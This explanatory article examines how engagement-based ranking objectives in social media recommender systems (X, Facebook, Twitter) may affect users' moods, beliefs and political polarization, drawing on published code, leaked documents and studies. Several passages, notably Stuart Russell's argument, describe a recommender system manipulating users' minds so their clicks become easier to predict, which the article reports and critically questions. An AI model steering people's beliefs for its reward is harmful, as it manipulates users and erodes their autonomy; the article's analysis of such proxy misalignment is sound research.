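# Societal risk from neural-network systems that choose what people read

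## How a feed is ranked, and why its objective is called a safety matter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a pool too large to look through. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X each use one to fill the feed, the stream of posts or videos that people see when they open the app. Online shops and music services also use them, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis by specialists in fields from law to psychology, treats social media as one major application among many. Feeds attract most of the concern because they mix news and politics with posts from friends, and because people mostly view whatever the feed shows them, without entering a query as they would in a search engine.

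A recommender system orders posts to maximise a quantity its builders choose, called the ranking objective. On the big platforms this is mostly engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Several AI researchers hold that the choice of objective can change how people feel, what they believe and how well their lives go. If they are right, choosing an objective is a safety decision, whether or not the company thinks of it as one. Public argument about these platforms, however, has often centred on moderation, meaning which posts a company deletes.

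### From a pool of millions to an ordered list

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and involves no prediction. X, formerly Twitter, still offers one, but its default is a ranked feed called "For You", according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X is the best worked example of ranking because it has published much of the code.

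According to the notes to its May 2026 release, X first gathers candidate posts (X, 2026). Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others are from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X finds these with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical settings tuned on past data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into such a list, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. According to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a blog post that explains the code, this stage cuts millions of posts down to thousands. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked authors and posts containing muted words.

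Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's record of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions for each candidate post. These include liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, lingering on it and following its author, as well as muting the author and reporting the post. X adapted the model from Grok-1, a language model released by Elon Musk's company xAI, and says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. The model therefore infers what makes a post relevant to a given person from that person's past actions, without engineers specifying it.

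Fifteen probabilities do not make an order, though. For that the system needs a value model, a formula that combines the predicted actions, each with a weight, into one score per post:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, sorts all the posts by score and shows those at the top.

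The weights encode the objective, and an invented example shows how much the ranking depends on them. Post A is a cousin's holiday photo, and post B is an angry post about politics. For one user, the model predicts the following.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (cousin's photo) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
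| Post B (angry politics) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.85 |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first. If a comment counts fifteen times as much as a like and a share thirty times, the political post scores almost three times as high as the photo, even though the user and the predictions are the same. Much smaller weights can also reverse the order. If comments and shares carry the same weight, the political post ranks first once that weight exceeds about 2.15 times the weight of a like.

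X uses weights like these. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays figures that a Business Insider reporter drew from X's source code in August 2026. A like is worth 0.5, a repost 1, a reply about 5, and copying the post's link about 20. Under the first three weights, with a share counted as a repost, the invented photo post scores 0.16 and the political post 0.355. X also subtracts points for negative reactions. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists weights of −234 for a predicted report, about −59 for a mute, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −31 for a block. A one-in-a-thousand chance that our user reports the political post would lower its score by 0.234, to 0.121, and put the cousin's photo back on top.

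Platforms adjust these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* noted about the code Twitter released in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of X's later releases, reports that the "not interested" penalty grew in steps from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, while the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Most users would have had no way to notice these changes.

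### The argument in five steps

The case for calling this a safety matter has come from several people in several forms. Put together, it runs:

1. Recommender systems choose much of what people read and watch.
2. The ranking objective decides what the systems choose.
3. What people see changes their moods and beliefs.
4. The usual objective, engagement, is a proxy (a measurable quantity standing in for the thing one cares about), and it departs from people's interests.
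5. So whoever chooses the objective affects the welfare of billions of people, and affects it more as the systems improve.

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.60 billion people using at least one of its apps on an average day in June 2026, 3% more than a year before. The count includes WhatsApp, which people mostly use for messaging, so somewhat fewer people look at a ranked feed on a Meta app. It excludes people who use only YouTube, TikTok or X.

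The objective determines what the systems choose almost by arithmetic, with two limits. First, a value model can only order posts that somebody wrote and that got through the filters. Second, the weights matter only if the mix of predicted actions varies from post to post. If people always liked and commented on the same posts, in the same proportions, changing the weights would change nothing. In practice the mix does vary, as Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, indicated in August 2026. He wrote that the predictor of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that exist to provoke. X had since changed how replies count, multiplying their weight by 15 when the post comes from a friend. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* includes Bier's post, and its writer adds that his own feed looked no better.

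Bier was responding to a study that bears on the use of engagement as a proxy. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 715 American X users fill in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and then scored the posts in each person's feeds against the answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Replies seem to explain much of this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, but people often reply to a post because it annoys them, and X weighted replies far above likes. Stanford HAI's summary also says that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That may be true, but a comparison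 of two feeds in the autumn of 2024 cannot show a trend. A post that clashes with a user's values is also not necessarily harmful, since some people want to read their opponents.

Clickbait is a simpler case of a proxy going wrong. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call it one of the earliest recognized examples of misalignment in these systems. Early recommenders maximized clicks, so they rewarded items with gripping headlines and no substance. Engineers responded with measures that were harder to game, such as the time a reader spends on the page before coming back, and later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues point out that a company that moves from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but make the product more addictive, which is harder to measure. They also describe Facebook's use of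 "meaningful social interactions" from 2017–2018 as an explicit proxy for well-being, and note that no outcome data had been released.

Some people who build recommenders do not accept that the proxy is so bad. Commenting on an essay about aligning recommenders, an engineer on Netflix's system did not know what it would mean to measure how aligned a system is, but said people would certainly choose Netflix's suggestions over a random list. Users say they want uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows, and the engineer asked which preference would be the real one if serving the documentaries made more people cancel. The engineer added that Netflix lives on subscriptions, so it gains from offering what people will pay for and has less reason to chase viewing time. This challenge is fair, but it is weakest for free feeds that sell advertising, which matter most here, because their users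 do not give that signal by paying.

The companies themselves report that their systems are improving. Meta (2025) told investors that better AI recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and 10% more on Threads, its rival to X. According to the five-step argument, this increase raises the stakes, though more time on a feed does not by itself show that anyone is worse off.

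The remaining claim is that what people see changes their moods and beliefs. The case for treating a feed's objective as a safety matter depends mostly on this claim, and it is the only one that published code cannot settle.

### Who does the steering

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, made the strongest form of the claim in a Twitter thread in March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. Elloi (2018) preserved the text in a mailing-list post, *Please show some conscience*. Chollet wrote that Facebook can measure nearly everything about its users and also controls the information they see. Together, these abilities provide the ingredients for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a reward. The operator could observe what people think, adjust what they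 see, and repeat until they hold the desired opinions. Chollet added that human psychology has known weaknesses, such as the desire for social approval, which nobody can patch the way they patch software.

Chollet said mass control of opinion had not happened yet because "we're really bad at AI". By his account, advertising systems across the industry ran until 2015 on logistic regression, a statistical method far simpler than a modern neural network, and deep learning only began to enter newsfeeds around 2016. X now ranks its whole feed with a transformer derived from a chatbot's, so primitive technology can no longer explain why such control has not appeared. Either nobody has seriously tried it or people are harder to steer than Chollet supposed.

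The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* took the second view at the time, arguing that Chollet underestimated how hard it is to change minds and drew a weak distinction between Facebook and other technology companies. The journalist Glenn Greenwald made a similar point about Google, Chollet's employer. According to Nautilus, Chollet replied that only Facebook combined an opaque newsfeed with a record of large-scale experiments on mood and opinion. He did not oppose algorithmic feeds as such. His essay "What worries me about AI", as summarized in *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, concluded that using AI as an interface to information is not the problem in itself.

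Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the algorithms that select content can cause harm without anyone intending it. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he wrote that these algorithms are not very intelligent but directly influence billions of people. They are usually designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. A system can do this by learning what each person likes, but Russell argued that it does better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thought that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the system tends to make users more extreme. Computing's *Social media* reports that in his BBC Reith Lectures he compared the algorithm to any rational entity that learns to modify its environment,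 in this case the user's mind, for reward.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, called this a "pretty bold and surprising claim", which seems right. The mechanism requires a system that plans ahead, giving up something now for easier clicks later, but X's published formula scores only a user's likely response to the post at hand. A simpler explanation for extreme content is that it gets clicks today, so even a system not designed to change users would show it. Users could still change as a side effect that isn't part of the objective.

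The two versions call for different remedies. If the danger is deliberate control, the concern is who runs the feed, so Chollet asked AI researchers to have nothing to do with Facebook. On Russell's account, a well-meaning company with a careless objective is also dangerous, so replacing its managers would achieve little.

### A million lost years, with very low confidence

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon sided with Russell in their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for people deciding where to direct charitable work. They considered a system better aligned if it served what users would want given more information and time to think. Their main reason for working on recommender systems was that it could be practice for aligning far more capable AI, but they also tried to quantify the direct harm from recommender systems.

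Vendrov and Nixon estimated the harm from the time people spend on these platforms. Facebook users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million. Vendrov and Nixon took 2.4 billion hours a day as the order of magnitude, which is 100 million person-years every year. They assumed that people's experience during those hours is 1% worse than it would be on an aligned system. This would mean a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years annually, each equal to a year of life in full health.

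The multiplication is sound, but the 1% is a guess that no measurement supports. They wrote that it "seems conservative" but allowed that the true total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, which gives a range from 10,000 years to 100 million. The top of that range would equal all the time people spend on these services, so the harm could reach it only by also affecting the rest of their lives. In a personal note on the priority scores they built from such figures, Vendrov reported "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

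The harshest criticism came from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments. He went through the four sources linked in the essay as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which he set aside. One concerned what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones reducing people's cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommender systems should be blamed for that when the cause could as easily be email. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem. He argued that without a specific problem to fix, one cannot know whether a given change to a feed will help or hurt. Vendrov agreed about the evidence, and in October 2021 a note was added to the essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

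He kept his conclusion. In his view, some changes, such as ranking by what users endorse on reflection, should do good even if today's feeds do no particular damage. Shah replied that they might not, since a system could learn those judgements badly from too few examples or remove all the mindless fun that people enjoy. The essay had already listed another risk, that a tool able to reduce anger can also increase it.

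The 2021 paper by Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and colleagues is more careful about harm. It calls the evidence that recommender systems create "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own, weak. It criticizes how companies handle problems, fixing them one at a time, after they have spread, and fixing the ones that their own staff and friends happen to notice. The paper borrows the idea of value alignment from AI safety, the problem of making a system act on the values of the people it acts for, and proposes that users help set the objective from the start. If the 1% turns out to be zero, the claim that feeds endanger people fails, but this proposal could still be justified.

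### What an experiment can measure

Ordinary comparisons between users will not show whether feeds change moods and beliefs. If heavy users of a ranked feed are angrier than light users, the feed may have made them angry, or angry people may be drawn to it. This problem is worse for feeds than for most products because the system learns from each person's clicks, so an angry person also gets an angrier feed. Epstein and Bernstein's study of X was observational, so it can describe what the feed amplified but not how that affected users.

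A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit a large group of users and randomly assign each one to the usual feed or an altered one, so the two groups are similar on average in everything, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Some weeks later both groups answer the same questions, and the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of altering the feed.

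Researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people, so that they can compare effects across different questions. Suppose people rate their warmth towards the other political party from 0 to 100, and the SD of their answers is 20 points. A feed that moves the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Nobody would notice that change in a friend, but readers of the same result can reasonably disagree about whether it is negligible in a hundred million people at once.

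Sample size also affects precision. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 SD, so an effect of 0.05 SD would be indistinguishable from zero. With 10,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.03 SD. A finding of "no significant effect" in a small study therefore doesn't rule out a small effect.

Even a large randomized experiment misses the effect of ranking on what people publish. It changes the feed for some users and leaves the rest of the platform as it was. Politicians, newspapers and influencers keep writing for the old objective, because it still ranks the feeds of most of their audience. If engagement ranking does its harm mainly by changing what they write, both groups in the experiment are exposed to that harm, and comparing them will not reveal it.

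## Facebook's 2018 change of objective to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking objective for all of its users at once. Politicians and publishers had to take the new objective into account, so this case can give some idea of how ranking affects what people write, which an experiment on a sample of readers cannot. Researchers also have far more evidence than usual from inside the company, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of documents in 2021.

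*Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the announcement by the head of Facebook's News Feed, says that before the change Facebook ordered posts by signals such as how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. After the change, it would also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and it would favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and businesses. Facebook had therefore already ranked by engagement, and the change gave more weight to the kinds of engagement that involve other people.

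Facebook's stated aim was to improve users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that public content was "crowding out the personal moments" (DW, *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed*, 2018). He cited research finding that passive viewing did people less good than contact with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that posts about people's own lives had been declining for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reported that the company drew up the new metric quickly that December. The two motives are compatible, and one employee linked them in a training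 video, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reports Zuckerberg's earlier statement that use had dropped by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5% of the total. He made it 20 days after the announcement, so most of that drop probably came from earlier changes.

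### How Facebook scored an interaction

To measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, Facebook gave each kind of action a number of points. Hagey and Horwitz published the values.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare with text, RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. These points were only part of the ranking. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked material, reports that the ranking used more than 10,000 variables and that the average post scored a few hundred points, though some reached a billion.

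The five-point reactions were the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" emoji that Facebook had added beside the like button in 2016. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each as five likes since 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji meant the post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). But an angry face can mean that the reader shares the author's anger or that the reader is angry with the author, and the formula counted both in the post's favour. Other things equal, a post with 100 angry faces ranked above a post with 400 likes. Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and they had no way of knowing that this would spread those posts further.

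Staff proposed a lower weight for reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half times that of a like. Later it set the weight of "angry" to zero, and engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post on the Merrill and Oremus report. If that is right, Facebook had rewarded anger for about three years without gaining engagement, and checking the weight sooner could have helped its users without hurting its profits.

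### What Facebook's researchers found

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble attracting readers to its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Mosseri had promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, but posts that don't ask for a reaction can still start arguments.

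Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. Not every provocative publisher prospered. The right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic over the same months, while ABC News lost 12%. Facebook had cut the reach of publishers in general, and Peretti was describing how publishers competed for the reach that remained.

Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. In an internal report of April 2019, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement; they said they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. More seriously, some European parties told Facebook that they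 had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

The researchers traced much of the problem to reshares, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violence "inordinately prevalent". *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) reproduces internal documents that explain why the formula favoured reshares. The metric measured interactions between friends, so a user's like on a newspaper's post counted for nothing. The newspaper scored only if the user reshared its post and friends then commented on it or reshared it again. Facebook predicted how much of this later activity a post would cause, which it called "downstream MSI", and ranked posts higher if they were likely to cause a lot. Politicians and publishers who wanted reach therefore had to write things that people would reshare and discuss, and an accurate report that people read but didn't pass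 on did badly.

In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Its integrity team, the staff responsible for the quality of content, wanted to extend the change to all topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, put the proposal to Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, on one condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits.

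Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Backstrom argued that people will find some way to exploit any optimization, and that the integrity team's job was to track this down. According to Canal Meio, another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that Facebook had tested several versions of the metric before launch and kept revising the formula.

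A former integrity worker quoted in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that some of the leaked internal posts were much more credible than others, and that it was hard to tell which because names and job titles were blacked out. The parties' complaints are self-reports from people with a reason to blame the algorithm for their own nastiness. The test on civic and health posts is better evidence because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the result, though Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the effect was.

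### A model of the change, and two surveys

Germano and colleagues, three university researchers who took no part in the company's research, asked whether a change like this would be expected to raise polarization and then whether it did. In their model, people look for information about something that has a true value, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a rough estimate of that value, and each news item carries one too. Both sets of estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true value. People mostly prefer items from their own side and are more likely to click on items near the top of the list. Some who click on an item also like or share it, which the researchers call highlighting. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a highlight adds a further η (eta), and the most popular items go to the top of the list for the next reader.

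The outcome depends on who highlights. People in the model highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own view, and those with extreme views do it more readily. In the simplest version, the probability that someone z standard deviations from the centre will highlight an item close to their own view is

1 − e^(−z²/2)

which is zero for a person at the exact centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. The popularity of an item then grows in proportion to 1 + η × h, where h stands for how much highlighting its position attracts. When η is zero, all items gain popularity at the same rate and clicks cluster around the truth. Suppose instead that η is 30, that items and readers have the same spread, and that readers are equally willing to click on either side. An item one standard deviation from the centre then gains popularity about 2.4 times as fast as an item at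 the centre, because the many moderate readers click but almost never highlight. The extreme item rises, moderates see it first, and some of them click on it.

As η increases, so do engagement, polarization and misinformation. Misinformation here means the average distance between the truth and what people click on. Because the model puts the truth in the middle of opinion, extreme items are always false in it, so the result may not hold where one camp is right. The result depends just as much on the assumption that people with extreme views are more likely to highlight items. If everybody is equally likely to highlight, as may be the case with restaurant reviews, a higher η can bring people closer to the truth. This gives some support to Facebook's decision to change the ranking of civic and health posts first.

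To test the prediction, Germano and colleagues compared people more and less exposed to Facebook, before and after January 2018. Any trend that affected both groups equally cancels out. Their Italian data came from 26,558 interviews by the pollster Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. After the change, people who relied on the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to everyone else, to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from a base of 36% across the sample. That is about 0.1 SD. Their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards others, rose by about 0.12 SD. (The article's text puts this at 0.9 SD, but its table has a rise of 0.067 on a measure whose SD is 0.57.)

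The US analysis compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using 11,234 responses to Pew Research Center surveys. Facebook users became about 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a base of 19%. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from less than 1 point to 14 points. With fewer controls, the estimate falls to 4 points and is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

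These results fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. The Ipsos survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use served as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the effect became statistically significant only from the third month after the update. Germano and colleagues show that the estimates are larger when January to March are left out, which addresses the effect of the campaign but not of its aftermath. In America, the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. If moderates were more likely to quit Facebook over it, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their views. On the other hand, parties that became harsher on Facebook may also have become harsher on television, which would have affected the comparison groups and made the estimate smaller than the true effect.

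An experiment gives firmer support for the loop between highlighting and ranking. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), including Germano and Gómez, built a small news site and recruited hundreds of people to use it. Each person saw a list of up to ten articles, chose one and could then highlight it, and these choices reordered the list for the next person. In one version, only clicks affected the ranking and everyone had the same list. In the other, highlighting an article gave it a large ranking bonus, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing users had separate lists shaped mainly by their own group's choices. People using the second version clicked on more extreme articles, and the choices of left-wing and right-wing users moved further apart.

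The experiment changed the bonus and the personalization together, so it can't separate their effects, though simulations by the same group varied them one at a time. It also measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe. The articles were fixed in advance, so nobody could write a new one to suit the ranking.

### How ranking changes what people post

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary without new data, Clementson (2026) argues that engagement ranking acts as a "selection environment". It gives some messages more reach than others, and people who post learn which ones spread and write to suit the ranking. Over time, this changes what is available for everyone to read. The supply effect would reach even people who use a chronological feed, so an experiment that compares feeds could find little persuasion even if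 the platform were making politics worse.

The sociologist Petter Törnberg argues in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?* (2026) that feeds have changed politics mainly by making politicians, journalists and movements compete for attention that platforms measure and price, and much less by changing voters' opinions. On this view, politicians have a reason to be outrageous without anyone ordering it, because outrageous politicians get heard.

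The evidence for the supply effect is piecemeal. Different platforms reward different kinds of writing. Törnberg analysed posts on three networks for a preprint described in *Was Aufmerksamkeit wert ist*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. On X, insults and attacks on people's identity got more reposts, and nuanced argument got fewer. On Mastodon, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, posts with argument and compassion did better. But the three networks attract different people, so ranking may explain only part of the contrast. The study also did not follow authors to see whether they changed what they wrote.

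There is some evidence that feedback changes what people post. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. The Swaddle's *How Retweets and Likes on Social Media ‘Reward’ Moral Outrage* reports that twice the likes and retweets led to 2–3% more outrage. That effect is small, though it could add up over hundreds of posts, and it was stronger among people with politically moderate friends and followers. The study looked at ordinary users, and a political party's social media team, which studies its numbers professionally, would presumably learn faster.

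The Polish and Spanish parties give the most direct testimony because they said they had deliberately adapted to Facebook's change. Measurements of what appeared on Facebook are harder to interpret. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but a separatist crisis would make people angrier under any algorithm. A better test would compare how the same parties' and publishers' posts changed after January 2018 on Facebook and elsewhere. The supply effect is a likely consequence of engagement ranking, but its size will remain unknown until someone runs such a test.

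### Why a company might keep a harmful objective

In 2020 Zuckerberg would accept a fix only if it did not reduce engagement much. The pressure to protect engagement seems to have grown once TikTok became a serious rival. In March 2026 Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at Meta and TikTok. A Meta engineer they called Tim told them that senior management wanted more "borderline" content in feeds, meaning legal but harmful material such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. The reason he had heard was that "the stock price is down", as quoted in OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement*. Meta had earlier worked to limit such posts. According to Tim, as reported by Arise News, a senior vice president ended that policy while colleagues looked for another 2% or 3% of revenue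 for the next quarter.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that the company launched Reels, Instagram's answer to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. Internal research he shared found 75% more bullying and harassment in comments on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram, according to Liberal.gr's *Πληροφοριοδότες καταγγέλλουν ότι Meta και TikTok θυσίασαν την ασφάλεια για τα κέρδη*, a Greek report on the BBC's findings. Another former employee said that Meta put 700 people to work on growing Reels while refusing its safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for elections, according to Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers*. In the same article, Meta said it was wrong to suggest that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its spending on safety and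 its new accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims about it "fabricated".

The accusers are mostly former staff, and their accounts concern safeguards and staffing more than the weights in the ranking formula. Stepanov's memo is more relevant because she wrote it at the time and it concerns a particular term in the formula. Together, the accounts and the memo suggest why a firm might keep an objective that its own researchers call harmful. Some fixes, such as dropping the angry reaction, don't reduce engagement, but others do, and a company that makes those alone may lose users to a rival that doesn't.

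Germano and colleagues propose a tax on every like and share, which would make it less profitable for a platform to promote posts that attract them. Their model contains only one platform, but a tax on all platforms would at least not put the most careful one at a disadvantage. The tax would also apply to holiday photos and restaurant tips, where promoting popular posts does no harm. They suggest different rates for politics and entertainment, which would require someone to decide which posts are political.

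## Twitter's engagement ranking compared with what users said they wanted

Facebook's 2018 formula counted comments and reshares as signs that people valued a post. Twitter's ranking rested on the same assumption, that what people do shows what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, five months before Twitter became X, they asked 806 American Twitter users, post by post, whether they wanted what the ranking had picked for them.

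Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two sets together. For every post, they asked how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to be shown posts like it on Twitter. If the participant thought a post was political, they also asked about its leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and whether it made the participant feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Participants could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

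Because the same people rated both feeds, differences in temperament or politics cannot explain the results. Comparing against the chronological feed also controls for whom people follow. Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but those users may have chosen to follow emotional accounts.

The table gives the difference between the feeds in SD. Positive numbers mean that the ranked feed scored higher.

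| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | about 0 |
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and its posts made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). It left readers a little happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings on whether users come back.

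In everyday terms, these effects are modest. According to a preprint of the study (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), readers saw hostility towards the other side in about 8.5% of chronological posts and 11.6% of ranked ones. If "no" counts as −1 and "yes" as +1, political posts averaged 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the ranked one, so "yes" far outnumbered "no" in both. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, but the audit found that users were almost no more satisfied with that feed overall and were less satisfied with its political posts.

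Factors other than engagement probably also shaped the ranking that month. Posts by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, filled 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 places in the ranked feeds, more than four times as many as any other account's. Platformer had alleged that Twitter changed its code to boost his posts, which he denied. Since 77% of participants leaned left, his posts may explain some of the irritation, though the ranked feed also made right-leaning participants feel worse about their opponents. Participants gave each rating just after reading a post, so the audit did not measure whether any change in feeling lasted. A later experiment on X examined that question.

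### A third feed, built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. For each person, they took the roughly twenty posts from both feeds, put the ones the person marked "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less hostility between the two political sides.

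Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced partisan posts almost entirely by dropping posts from the other side. It reduced hostility by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but roughly as many Democrats insulting Republicans. This ranking and Twitter's feed did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' feelings about the two sides. A platform could therefore give people what they say they want without making them feel any friendlier toward the other party.

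The researchers also tried a variant that ranked less hostile posts first when users had given the same answer about them. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more from their own side. The tie-break can have this effect because the answers are coarse, so when many posts get a "yes", it decides much of the feed. But the researchers chose the tie-break without asking users about it.

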